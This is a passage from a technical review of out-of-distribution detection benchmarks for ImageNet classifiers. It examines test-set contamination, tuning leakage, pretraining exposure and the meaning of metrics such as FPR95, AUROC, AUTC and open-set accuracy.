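A set built around one network's mistakes can become easier when the network changes. In the same comparison, the best FPR95 on ImageNet-O was 69.2% for a ResNet-50, ten points higher than on NINCO, but 18.0% for EVA02-L, only about one point higher than on NINCO. Human mistakes aren't tied to a particular network, and Fi-ImageNet-1K was the hardest set for all eight main backbones.

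Selecting images that are hard to classify also tends to select mislabelled ones. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the validation images that all of 66 supervised classifiers got wrong. Judged against ReImageNet, 61% of these images had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all validation images. The counts imply that this group contained about 21% of the wrongly labelled images but less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

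The same thing can happen when someone builds an OOD set from images that a detector accepts. Suppose 5% of the candidates contain an ImageNet object, and the detector accepts 95% of those and 20% of the real OOD images. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts about 48 ID images and 190 OOD ones, so contamination rises from 5% to 20%. A stronger detector makes the contamination worse because it accepts fewer OOD images.

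Careful checking after the selection can remove many of these errors. To build ImageNet-A, for example, people picked the clear images from photographs of ImageNet classes that ResNet-50 networks had misclassified. An annotator working for Guo found wrong labels on 10% of the ImageNet-A images they could decide, about the same rate as in ImageNet itself. Fi-ImageNet-1K also had its main check after the selection, which is a good reason to trust it more than ImageNet-O.

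But checking hard images doesn't make them representative. Like a score on NINCO, EVA02-L's 65.0% does not estimate how often the detector would fail in use, where most unfamiliar objects would not have been selected through a search for an ImageNet class and a human check. The 65.0% is 3.8 times its NINCO result, but earlier tests did not necessarily understate the risk by that factor, because NINCO's images were also chosen partly for difficulty.

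The score is more directly relevant to cleaning a dataset, where the aim is to find the OOD images that human labellers missed. At the usual threshold, EVA02-L would flag about 229 of the 655 OOD images, along with 2,418 of the 48,365 ID images. About one in twelve flagged images would be OOD, and someone reviewing them would still miss nearly two-thirds of the OOD images in the dataset.

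## The OpenOOD protocol and the data that detectors have already seen

Two papers can report different results for the same detection score only because they used different out-of-distribution images or tuned the score differently. Zhang and colleagues compared the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern. Their benchmark suite, OpenOOD, fixes these choices in advance. Its first version mostly used small images such as those in CIFAR, and version 1.5, released in 2023, added large-scale tests on ImageNet.

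### The fixed splits

| Role | Images |
|---|---|
| ID test | 45,000 ImageNet validation images |
| ID tuning | The other 5,000 validation images |
| Near-OOD test | SSB-hard (49,000) and NINCO (5,879) |
| Far-OOD test | iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O |
| OOD tuning | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O |

The protocol doesn't change ImageNet's training set, so anyone can test an existing network without retraining it. Many scores have a setting to choose, such as the ceiling in ReAct or the number of neighbours in KNN. OpenOOD's software tries a range of values on the tuning images, keeps the one with the highest AUROC, and uses only that one on the test images.

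This fixed a problem with several earlier methods, including ODIN, which were tuned on the OOD images from the test itself, making their results too optimistic. The first version of OpenOOD provided OOD images for methods that train on them, but these shared classes with its test images. According to Zhang and colleagues, this silently turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Version 1.5 keeps the training, tuning and test images separate. For ImageNet-1K, it provides no OOD training images because it is hard to find any that don't overlap with the test sets.

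Tuning and test images are less well separated for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues' rule is that the two sets should share no categories, but OpenImage-O supplies images for both and has no categories to compare.

### SSB-hard and NINCO in one average

OpenOOD's near-OOD result is the unweighted average of the AUROCs on SSB-hard and NINCO. NINCO, which was checked by hand, therefore counts as much as SSB-hard, in which about 42% of the images show ImageNet objects.

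The effect on AUROC is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the share of an OOD set that is really ID, $b$ the probability that an ordinary ID image outscores one of those images, and $g$ the probability that it outscores a real OOD image. Then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = p\,b + (1-p)\,g$$

A detector that separated real OOD images perfectly ($g=1$) and treated the ImageNet objects in SSB-hard like any other ImageNet objects ($b=0.5$) would score only 79% on SSB-hard. Even if it scored 100% on NINCO, its near-OOD average would be just under 90%.

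Some detectors score higher than 79% on SSB-hard. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured 88.0% for ViM on a ConvNeXtV2-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K. By the formula, $b$ must then be at least 71%, so the detector gave low scores to many images that show ImageNet objects. Some of those objects may be small or unusual, but rejecting them still raises the detector's benchmark score.

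Lee and Kang also published results for each dataset separately, covering 11 scores on 11 backbones. On the standard ResNet-50, their near-OOD averages for MSP, max-logit, energy and ViM were within 0.02 points of those of Zhang and colleagues. The table gives AUROC for some of the scores on two backbones.

| Score | ResNet-50, SSB-hard | ResNet-50, NINCO | SwinV2-B, SSB-hard | SwinV2-B, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
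| MSP | 72.1% | 79.9% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| Max-logit | 72.5% | 80.4% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Energy | 72.1% | 79.7% | 84.1% | 85.8% |
| ReAct | 73.0% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 91.4% |
| KNN | 63.0% | 80.0% | 74.5% | 88.2% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 78.6% | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 65.1% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 92.5% |

KNN's poor near-OOD result on ImageNet comes entirely from SSB-hard. On the ResNet-50, KNN was nine points worse than MSP on SSB-hard but level with it on NINCO. The same is mostly true of Mahalanobis++. The average alone would wrongly suggest that these scores struggle with near-OOD images in general.

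On SwinV2-B the two sets reverse the order. Energy beat Mahalanobis++ by 4.6 points on SSB-hard and lost by 6.8 on NINCO, while their averages differ by only about one point. Of the eleven scores, energy came second on SSB-hard and last on NINCO. (By FPR95 the reversal is milder, with energy first on SSB-hard and fourth on NINCO.)

SwinV2-B is an extreme case. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation between the two orders, calculated from Lee and Kang's results, has a median of 0.73 across the 11 backbones, but it is only 0.38 on the ResNet-50 and 0.08 on SwinV2-B. The best score on SSB-hard was also the best on NINCO for just four of the backbones.

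Contamination probably explains part of the disagreement, but SSB-hard and NINCO also differ in subject and style, since SSB-hard comes from ImageNet-21K, unlike nearly all of NINCO. Whatever the cause, a paper that follows OpenOOD should report the two results separately.

### The leaderboard

OpenOOD ranks methods on a public website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). Two of its six leaderboards are for ImageNet-1K, and one of those two uses full-spectrum testing. In January 2026, the only news item on the page was the launch announcement from June 2023, so a high rank there is weak evidence that a method beats more recent ones.

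The best near-OOD AUROC in the 2023 paper was 82.2%, from a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and scored with ASH. Lee and Kang's own score averages 91.2% on ConvNeXtV2-B. Much of that difference comes from the backbone, since plain MSP already averages 85.3% on it. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues saw no such advantage with two transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K. ASH and ReAct, the two best scores on the ResNet-50, did much worse on both transformers, even though these classified images about five points more accurately.

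### When a fitted score learns the dataset

Using separate tuning images prevents a method from memorising the test images, but the method can still learn what a particular dataset looks like. For example, a score fitted on half of Textures and tested on the other half could do very well by recognising close-up photographs of surfaces. That result would be little evidence that the score can detect gramophones or fur seals.

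Lee and Kang measured how much this matters by comparing two protocols. They split the ID validation images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each OOD dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. Write $\hat s_X$ for the score that results from fitting on the images $X$. In the within-dataset protocol, the fit uses half of the dataset on which the test will take place:

$$w(t) = \text{AUROC}\big(\hat s_{A\,\cup\, t_a} \;\big|\; B,\, t_b\big)$$

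In the hold-out protocol, the fit uses only the other OOD datasets:

$$h(t) = \text{AUROC}\big(\hat s_{A\,\cup\,\bigcup_{u\neq t} u_a} \;\big|\; B,\, t_b\big)$$

Both formulas test on the same images, $B$ and $t_b$. Lee and Kang call the average difference the inflation:

$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big(w(t)-h(t)\big)$$

For ImageNet, $T$ is OpenOOD's five test sets. The hold-out protocol is closer to real use because the unfamiliar images a detector receives once deployed rarely come from a dataset its developers already had.

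As a starting point they needed a score with nothing to tune, and they built one from the Mahalanobis++ distances $d_c$ between an image and each class. With the sign chosen so that higher means ID, it is

$$s_{\text{VarRatio}} = \log \operatorname{Var}_c d_c - \log \min_c d_c$$

An image gets a high score if it lies close to one class and its distances to the classes vary a lot. The table shows how the results, averaged over the 11 backbones, change as the number of fitted parameters increases. The 13 measures include the nearest distance and the gap between the two largest logits. The last two rows use all the features.

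| What the fit used | Fitted numbers | AUROC, within dataset | AUROC, dataset held out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0 | 89.13% | 89.13% | 0 |
| One constant, tuned on OpenOOD's tuning source | 1 | 89.40% | 89.41% | −0.02 |
| One constant, tuned on the tested dataset | 1 | 89.91% | 89.39% | 0.52 |
| 13 measures, linear | 13 | 92.09% | 90.15% | 1.94 |
| 13 measures, small neural network | About 140,000 | 93.37% | 89.84% | 3.53 |
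| All features, linear | About 1,000 | 98.91% | 91.65% | 7.26 |
| All features, small neural network | About 660,000 | 99.08% | 91.41% | 7.68 |

(Lee and Kang calculated the inflation before rounding.)

The linear fit on all features scores almost perfectly under the usual check, where it is fitted on part of the test dataset, but drops to 91.65% on a dataset it was not fitted on. Its lead over VarRatio shrinks from 9.78 points to 2.52. The loss looks worse in FPR95, where the fit accepted 5.0% of the OOD images within a dataset and 35.3% with the dataset held out, compared with 41.7% for VarRatio. Fitting on OOD images therefore helped, but much less than the usual check suggests.

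The SSB-hard results support their reading. The fit averaged 98.91% over five datasets, so it must have reached at least 94.5% on each, including SSB-hard. By the earlier formula, an ordinary ID image must then have outscored the ID images in SSB-hard at least 87% of the time. A score that measured the absence of ImageNet objects could hardly do that, because those images contain them. The fit must have been detecting some other difference in SSB-hard's photographs. SSB-hard also had the largest inflation of the five datasets for this fit, at 15.1 points, against 2.8 for OpenImage-O.

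### Why the inflation arises

The inflation depends more on whether the fit can identify which class an image resembles than on the number of fitted values. A neural network with 540,000 fitted values, using only the 13 measures, inflated the result by 3.6 points, half as much as the linear fit on about 1,000 features.

Lee and Kang showed this with the 1,000 class distances. They trained one linear fit on the distances in their usual order and another on the same distances sorted by size, which keeps every number but hides which class it belongs to. The inflation was 8.3 points with the usual order and 3.1 with the sorted order, and it was larger with the usual order on all 11 backbones. A fit on the unsorted distances can learn, for example, that images near "honeycomb" tend to come from Textures, which it can't learn from the sorted ones.

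For linear scores there is also a formula. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the average ID image to the average image of dataset $t$, with lengths and angles measured relative to the scatter of the features. The separation $d'$ between two groups of scores is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. A fit that has seen dataset $t$ can point straight along $\Delta_t$ and reach a separation of $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$. A fit on the other datasets points along their average displacement instead. If the angle between the two directions is $\theta_t$, it reaches only $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t$, and the loss is

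$$d'_{\text{within}} - d'_{\text{held out}} = \lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

With the 13 measures, the displacement had an average length of 1.61 and an average cosine of 0.89, so the formula gives a loss of about 0.18. Thirteen random directions through the features had a much shorter displacement, 0.55, but a cosine of only 0.40, which gives a loss of about 0.33. The random directions therefore lose more, even though they separate the groups less initially. Across 274 combinations of backbone and input, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.973. The formula is useful in practice because it predicts the loss this well using only the images used for fitting.

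### How safe is ordinary tuning?

Most post-hoc scores have one or two settings rather than a thousand, so the row for OpenOOD's tuning source is the most relevant to published results. Choosing a single constant on OpenImage-O caused no inflation on average, and no backbone's result changed by more than 0.28 points in either direction. Lee and Kang conclude that tuning a single constant this way is sound.

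That result is somewhat reassuring for OpenOOD. But the test covered only one constant in one family of scores, which controls how much the variance of the distances counts. A method with several interacting settings could behave differently. OpenImage-O is also one of the five test sets, so a fifth of the average still comes from the dataset that supplied the tuning data.

Holding out a dataset may also fail to remove everything the benchmark datasets have in common. With the unsorted distances, the inflation fell from 13.7 points when the detector was fitted on one other dataset to 8.3 with four, and was still falling. Five datasets are too few to tell where it would level off.

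Leakage can also happen slowly, however the images are split, when researchers try many ideas for a new score and publish the one that does best on the usual test sets. This tunes the form of the score to the test data. New test sets such as Fi-ImageNet-1K are a useful check because older methods can't have been designed around them.

### Backbones that have seen the outside classes

A detector's backbone can also expose it to the test data before any tuning begins. SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD both consist of images from ImageNet-21K, and many of the strongest backbones were pretrained on that collection before being fine-tuned on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Such a backbone has already been trained to recognize the classes that the detector is later supposed to flag as out-of-distribution, and its training data may even have included the same photographs.

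Krumpl and colleagues argue that this could inflate results on ImageNet-OOD. A check in the NINCO paper suggests otherwise, since pretraining helped about as much on the few NINCO classes missing from ImageNet-21K as on the rest. But nearly all of NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, so the check provides little evidence about the effect of seeing the test photographs themselves during pretraining.

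Lee and Kang's results allow a rough test of the second possibility. If seeing the photographs were a large advantage, pretraining on ImageNet-21K should raise AUROC more on SSB-hard than on NINCO. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between three backbones pretrained this way and related ones trained only on ImageNet-1K.

| Backbones compared | MSP, SSB-hard | MSP, NINCO | Mahalanobis++, SSB-hard | Mahalanobis++, NINCO |
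|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B and ConvNeXt-B | +6.6 | +7.4 | +10.2 | +7.8 |
| SwinV2-B and Swin-B | +8.3 | +8.1 | +2.2 | +5.1 |
| DeiT3-B and ViT-B | +5.3 | +2.5 | +5.6 | +2.4 |

The gain was larger on SSB-hard in four of the six comparisons, but the averages are close, at 6.4 points on SSB-hard and 5.6 on NINCO. These results show no clear sign of a special advantage on SSB-hard, but they are weak evidence because the paired networks also differ in design and training recipe, SSB-hard leaves more room for improvement, and its contamination affects the figures. A proper test would be to pretrain the same network twice, once with the test classes and once without.

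How much the exposure matters also depends on the comparison. Two scores computed from the same backbone share any advantage from the exposure, although one may benefit more than the other. The problem is greater when someone compares a backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21K with one trained on only the 1,000 classes and attributes the difference to better detection of unfamiliar objects. Broad pretraining does help if the objects a system encounters in use are also in ImageNet-21K, but it may help much less with objects that no large photo collection contains.

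### Trained classes used as outside data

A more serious fault arises when the class labelled OOD is one that the detector treats as ID. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents in which a detector had an AUROC of 32.6% at recognising memos as OOD, far worse than guessing. The network had trained on memos, and the detector had used them to learn what ID documents look like, so accepting them was correct. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

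Balachandran's test for leaked classes requires no retraining. A simple classifier with access to the labels should separate a leaked class almost perfectly, since the network has learned to recognise it, but a detector fitted only on ID data should do badly, since the class is part of that data. The test flags a leak when the classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and the Mahalanobis and KNN detectors both score below 65%. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and gave one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

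Balachandran then applied it to 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets and got one alarm, for a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. This is probably another false alarm, because CIFAR-10's broad categories resemble many of CIFAR-100's narrower ones, and the same pair caused no alarm with a different network. Standard image benchmarks therefore seem largely free of this fault. But every network in the audit was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and Balachandran leaves large ImageNet benchmarks to later work.

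In 20 of the control cases, the network had trained on the outside class, but the detector left that class out when it learned what ID data looks like. The better detector's AUROC was then between 81% and 100%, compared with 25% to 78% when it included the class. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21K has similarly seen classes that are left out of the ID data, so exposure could plausibly make a class easier to detect. But the image tests include no matching networks that never saw the class, so they can't show how much seeing it helped. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K may also erase some of what a backbone learned about the other classes.

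### A benchmark made from new photographs

Krumpl and colleagues built their dataset, ICONIC-444, entirely from new photographs. It has more than 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of small object, taken with a prototype industrial sorting machine. Objects slide down a chute and a camera photographs them as they fall in front of a blue background. The team ran one class at a time, cleaned the machine after each run and photographed each object only once. They then checked the images, partly with classifiers that flagged suspicious ones for a person to look at.

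This makes contamination much easier to control than in web photographs, which may have anything in the background. Of the 444 classes, 387 are food, such as nuts, grains and pasta, and 57 are not, such as glass and stones. Krumpl and colleagues defined four tasks, in which the ID classes are 7 kinds of almond product, 12 types of wheat, 29 kinds of kernel or 324 food-grade items. For each task, the remaining food classes are near-OOD and 51 of the non-food classes are far-OOD. The other six non-food classes are for tuning, so unlike OpenOOD's ImageNet test, the benchmark doesn't tune on images from a class it also tests. It also includes synthetic images and an "extreme" group of photographs from existing collections such as ImageNet and Places365.

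Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 post-hoc scores and concluded that reliable detection remains unsolved even for the far and extreme groups. Those results can't replace a test on ImageNet, because a detector for a sorting machine handles a narrow range of objects against a plain background. A backbone pretrained before the dataset was published can't have seen these photographs of almonds, but it may well have learned what an almond looks like.

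## What FPR95 and AUROC measure, and what they leave out

Two papers can report very different FPR95 values for the same detector, even with clean images and sound tuning, if one treats in-distribution images as the positive class and the other treats out-of-distribution images as positive.

### Two quantities called FPR95

Let $A(t)$ be the share of ID images that score at or above a threshold $t$, and $F(t)$ the share of OOD images that do. The two versions are

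$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{ID+}} = F(t_1) \;\text{ where } A(t_1)=0.95, \qquad \text{FPR95}_{\text{OOD+}} = 1-A(t_2) \;\text{ where } F(t_2)=0.05$$

The ID-positive version measures accepted OOD images, and the OOD-positive version measures flagged ID images.

Bitterwolf et al., Zhu et al. and Rozumnyi et al. use the ID-positive version, which *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (Averly, 2023) describes as conventional. Zhang et al. use the OOD-positive version, following the general machine-learning habit of calling the anomaly positive. Python packages also differ: pytorch-ood labels OOD images as positive in its `pytorch_ood.utils.metrics` module, while the detectors package labels ID images as positive. Averly avoids the ambiguity by including both groups in the measure's name, as in "FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95", where S-OOD means images of new classes.

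An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose detector A gives ID images normally distributed scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and OOD images scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. To accept 95% of ID images, the threshold must be 2 − 1.645 = 0.355, and 43% of OOD images score above that. To catch 95% of OOD images, it must be 2 × 1.645 = 3.29, and 90% of ID images score below that. For normal distributions AUROC has a simple formula, in which $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

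$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2-0}{\sqrt{1^2+2^2}}\right) = 81\%$$

Detector B has the same means, but with the two standard deviations swapped.

| Detector | FPR95, ID positive | FPR95, OOD positive | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (OOD scores more spread out) | 43% | 90% | 81% |
| B (ID scores more spread out) | 90% | 43% | 81% |

The choice of version therefore decides which detector looks better.

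The ID-positive version is easier to apply because a developer can set the threshold without any OOD images and use it for every test set. The OOD-positive version needs a separate threshold for each test set, but it measures how many ordinary images people would have to review to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones, which is a reasonable safety question.

### Why contamination above 5% matters more in one version

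ImageNet objects in an OOD set raise both versions of FPR95, but they raise the OOD-positive version far more once they make up over 5% of the set.

Take a detector that separates ID from OOD images perfectly, and suppose a share $p$ of the OOD test set is really ID and scores like other ID images. In the ID-positive version, its FPR95 is $0.95p$, as in the Species example earlier. In the OOD-positive version, it has to flag 95% of the test set. If $p$ is at most 5%, flagging the real OOD images is enough. Otherwise the threshold must rise until it also catches a share $(p-0.05)/p$ of the hidden ID images, and it then catches the same share of the ordinary ones:

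$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{OOD+}} = \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{0.05}{p}\right)$$

The table applies this to the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found.

| Test set | Images that are ID | Perfect detector, ID positive | Perfect detector, OOD positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 0% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% | 75.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 80.5% |
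| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 88.0% |
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 91.6% |

The OOD-positive FPR95 rises steeply once contamination passes 5%, reaching 17% at 6% contamination and 50% at 10%. It is therefore close to meaningless as an error rate on SSB-hard and Textures, both of which are in the OpenOOD suite.

Mislabelled images on the ID side have the opposite effect. In the ID-positive version, the 655 OOD images in ImageNet's validation set can use up a quarter of the 5% of ID images that a detector may reject. In the OOD-positive version, they can add at most 1.3 points to FPR95.

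### What AUROC averages over

AUROC is an average over every threshold. If $t_u$ is the threshold that accepts a share $u$ of ID images, then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1-\int_0^1 F(t_u)\,du$$

The ID-positive FPR95 is the value of $F$ at one point of this average, $u=0.95$. The average gives half its weight to thresholds that reject more than half of all ID images, although few people would want to run a detector that way. Only a tenth of the weight goes to thresholds that accept at least 90% of ID images.

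Detectors A and B can have the same AUROC even though B does much worse at the thresholds people are likely to use, because B makes up for it at other thresholds. For example, when both accept half of the ID images, B accepts 2% of OOD images and A accepts 16%.

FPR95 and AUROC also rank real detectors differently. The table shows four detection scores that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested with EVA02-L on Fi-ImageNet-1K. SCALE rescales the internal features before computing the energy, and KL-Matching compares the class probabilities with a typical pattern for each class.

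| Score | FPR95, ID positive | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| SCALE | 68.2% | 63.9% |
| MSP | 70.5% | 74.4% |
| KL-Matching | 75.4% | 80.1% |

Energy and SCALE have the best FPR95 of the four and the worst AUROC. Together, the two figures give some idea of how images score above the threshold. Energy rejects 32.8% of the OOD images, and at least 95% of ID images outscore each of those. Its AUROC is only 68.9%, which implies that an ID image outscores an accepted OOD image only about 55% of the time. For SCALE this is just under 50%, so the OOD images it accepts tend to score slightly higher than ID images. This makes no difference at a fixed threshold, where all accepted images are treated the same, but it would matter to someone who wanted to raise the threshold.

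The choice of measure can also change which test set looks harder. EVA02-L's best FPR95 is 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1K and 48.2% on ImageNet-1K-OOD, which makes Fi-ImageNet-1K look much harder. But its best AUROC is 84.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1K and 83.3% on ImageNet-1K-OOD, which makes ImageNet-1K-OOD look slightly harder. Contamination in ImageNet-1K-OOD is probably the main reason, because the best AUROC on the cleaned sample is 91.3%.

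*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection, calling AUROC "generally incoherent for comparisons of algorithms". It cites the statistician David Hand, who argues that averaging over thresholds amounts to averaging over how serious the two kinds of error are, with weights that depend on the detector's own scores, so AUROC weighs the errors differently for different detectors. This matters if someone knows roughly how serious each error is and will choose the threshold accordingly. AUROC still correctly describes how well a score ranks ID images above OOD ones, but a good overall ranking does not guarantee good decisions at one threshold.

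Choosing settings by AUROC, as OpenOOD's automatic search does, has a similar drawback, because the chosen setting may not have the lowest FPR95.

### When OOD images are rare

Neither FPR95 nor AUROC depends on the ratio of OOD to ID images. That helps when comparing test sets of different sizes, but it hides something that anyone running a detector would notice quickly, which is how many of its alarms are false. If a share $\pi$ of all incoming images is OOD, the share of flagged images that really are OOD, called precision, is

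$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,(1-F(t))}{\pi\,(1-F(t)) + (1-\pi)\,(1-A(t))}$$

At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, detector A flags 57% of OOD images. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are OOD, is 92% in a test with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, but 60% in a test with 45,000 ID images and NINCO's 5,879 OOD images.

Now suppose only 1% of images are OOD, or 100 out of 10,000. The detector flags 57 of those 100, along with 5% of the 9,900 ID images, or 495. Only 57 of the 552 flagged images are OOD, a precision of about 10%. Catching every OOD image would raise precision only to about 17%, because the 495 false alarms would remain.

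For half of its alarms to be real, detector A would have to accept about 99.6% of ID images, and it would then catch only 37% of OOD images. When OOD images are this rare, the results that matter are those at thresholds that allow far fewer false alarms than the one used for FPR95. Few benchmark papers report these results, and estimating them takes many ID images. Out of 45,000 ID images, only about 180 would fall below a threshold that accepts 99.6%.

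Zhang and colleagues define the formal aim of OOD detection with a related quantity, open space risk. It is the share of OOD images among all accepted images when both groups have equal weight:

$$R_O = \frac{F(t)}{F(t)+A(t)}$$

For detector A this is 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.95), or 31%. With 1% OOD images, the share would be under 0.5%. The risk is also inadequate on its own, since a detector could bring it close to zero by accepting only the few images it scores as most likely to be in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues themselves report AUROC and similar measures.

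### Measures that include precision or the size of the gap

AUPR is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall, the share of positive images that the detector finds:

$$\text{AUPR} = \int_0^1 \text{precision}(r)\,dr$$

With OOD images as the positive class, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) gives more weight to false alarms when OOD images are rare. But it uses the test set's ratio of OOD to ID images, which rarely resembles the ratio in use. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR equal to the OOD share, about 52% for SSB-hard with OpenOOD's 45,000 ID images, 12% for NINCO and just over 1% for Fi-ImageNet-1K. Comparing AUPR values from different test sets therefore requires reweighting the images to a common ratio. AUPR also depends on which class is positive, and the detectors package computes one value for ID and another for OOD.

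AUTC, the area under the threshold curves, addresses a different weakness. If every ID image scores 0.51 and every OOD image 0.49, AUROC is a perfect 100%, yet a tiny error in the threshold would ruin the detector. AUTC averages the two error rates over thresholds spaced evenly along the score itself. The pytorch-ood code computes it as the mean of two areas, one for each kind of error. For scores that run from 0 to 1, with higher meaning ID, this is

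$$\text{AUTC} = \frac12\int_0^1 \big[F(t) + 1-A(t)\big]\,dt$$

Lower is better. The area under $F$ equals the mean OOD score and the area under $A$ equals the mean ID score, so the formula reduces to

$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac12\big(1-(\bar s_{\text{ID}}-\bar s_{\text{OOD}})\big)$$

AUTC thus depends only on the difference between two averages, and in the example above it is 0.49, barely better than the 0.5 of a score with equal averages. Its main problem is that it can change even when the ranking of images does not. Suppose energies run from 0 to 20, with an ID mean of 12 and an OOD mean of 8. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the means differ by 0.2, and AUTC is 0.40. One extra image with an energy of 40 would double the range and raise AUTC to about 0.45, although the order of all the other images would be the same. Taking the logarithm of a score would also change its AUTC, although a suitably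 adjusted threshold would still make the same decisions. AUTC may be useful for judging one score on a fixed scale, but it is a poor way to compare scores with different units, such as energy and Mahalanobis distance.

### Measures that include the classifier's answers

A risk-coverage curve treats a wrong label on an ID image as an error too, as failure detection requires. Coverage is the share of all images the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted images for which the classifier's answer is wrong. Every accepted OOD image counts as wrong. If $W(t)$ is the share of ID images that the detector accepts and the classifier mislabels, then

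$$\text{coverage} = (1-\pi)A(t)+\pi F(t), \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{(1-\pi)W(t)+\pi F(t)}{\text{coverage}}$$

The area under the curve averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so like AUROC it includes thresholds that nobody would use.

When OOD images are rare, the risk also depends very little on how many of them the detector accepts. Suppose detector A works with a classifier that mislabels 10% of ID images, and 1% of incoming images are OOD. Even if every ID image the detector rejects is mislabelled, it still accepts half of the mislabelled ones. They make up 5.2% of accepted images, while OOD images make up only 0.5%. Someone who cares mainly about total errors would rightly want a more accurate classifier, but a large improvement in OOD detection would barely lower the risk.

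The Open-Set Classification Rate (OSCR) is a curve from open-set recognition, a closely related field that asks a system to classify known objects and reject unknown ones. It plots the share of ID images that the system both accepts and classifies correctly against the share of OOD images it accepts. If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of ID images, the area under the curve is

$$\text{AUOSCR} = a \times P(\text{correctly classified ID image outscores OOD image})$$

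Under AUOSCR, misclassified ID images never count as successes, so accepting them doesn't raise a detector's score. The drawback is that the factor $a$, the classifier's accuracy, limits the score, so even a perfect detector gets only 76% with a classifier that is right 76% of the time. In the comparison by Rabinowitz and colleagues, MSP's AUOSCR on NINCO rose from 66.4% with a ResNet-50 to 76.0% with Hiera-H, a much larger transformer, and some of that gain probably comes from better classification.

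### Fixing the threshold beforehand

All the measures so far either set the threshold using the test images or use every possible threshold. In practice, a developer has to choose a single threshold before the system receives any of the images it will be judged on. Operational Open-Set Accuracy (OOSA), which Cruz and colleagues proposed along with a detection score called PostMax, imitates this situation.

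Rabinowitz and colleagues adopt the protocol, choosing each threshold with 10,000 ImageNet-V2 photographs as known images and 10,000 OpenImage-O photographs as unknown ones. They then apply that threshold unchanged to five sets of 10,000 ImageNet validation images, together with unknown images from NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and the rest of OpenImage-O. The original protocol chose thresholds with images from the SSB sets. Rabinowitz and colleagues replaced these because more than 40% overlapped with ImageNet-1K, and high-scoring ImageNet objects among the "unknown" images could push the threshold too high.

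An overall accuracy at a fixed threshold $\tau$ has the general form

$$\text{accuracy}(\tau) = (1-\pi)\,P(\text{accepted and correct}\mid\text{ID}) + \pi\,P(\text{rejected}\mid\text{OOD})$$

It gives one number for the whole system, but that number depends on $\pi$, on the classifier's accuracy and on whether the images used to choose $\tau$ resemble those that come later. The results on OpenImage-O probably look somewhat better than they should because images from the same collection were among those used to choose $\tau$.

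The paper proposes a score called COSTARR, which measures how similar the image's features are to the average for the predicted class, both before and after the last layer weights them, and multiplies that similarity by the largest logit. COSTARR had the highest OOSA with all five networks and all four sets of unknown images. On NINCO with a ResNet-50, its OOSA was 69.3%, compared with 67.5% for MSP, 64.1% for max-logit and 62.3% for PostMax.

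Rabinowitz and colleagues chose SCALE and NNGuide as leading methods on the OpenOOD leaderboard, but both did worse than plain MSP on NINCO with all five networks. Both also had a lower AUOSCR than MSP with every network. AUOSCR uses no fixed threshold, so poorly transferred thresholds can't fully explain the results. A more likely reason is that accepting misclassified ID images improves a method's score on standard OOD tests but not on these measures.

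### The sampling error of FPR95

For a fixed threshold, the ID-positive FPR95 has the same kind of sampling error as the contamination shares earlier. Its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of OOD images. For the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1K, it is at most 1.95 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of at most 3.8. A typical NINCO class has 92 images, so its standard error can be as large as 5.2 points and the margin about 10. For all of NINCO the formula gives at most 0.65 points, but this is too optimistic as a guide to new classes, because photographs of the same class tend to succeed or fail together.

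Rozumnyi and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 other OOD sets. A subset drawn without replacement from a set of $N$ images varies less than the formula predicts, by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

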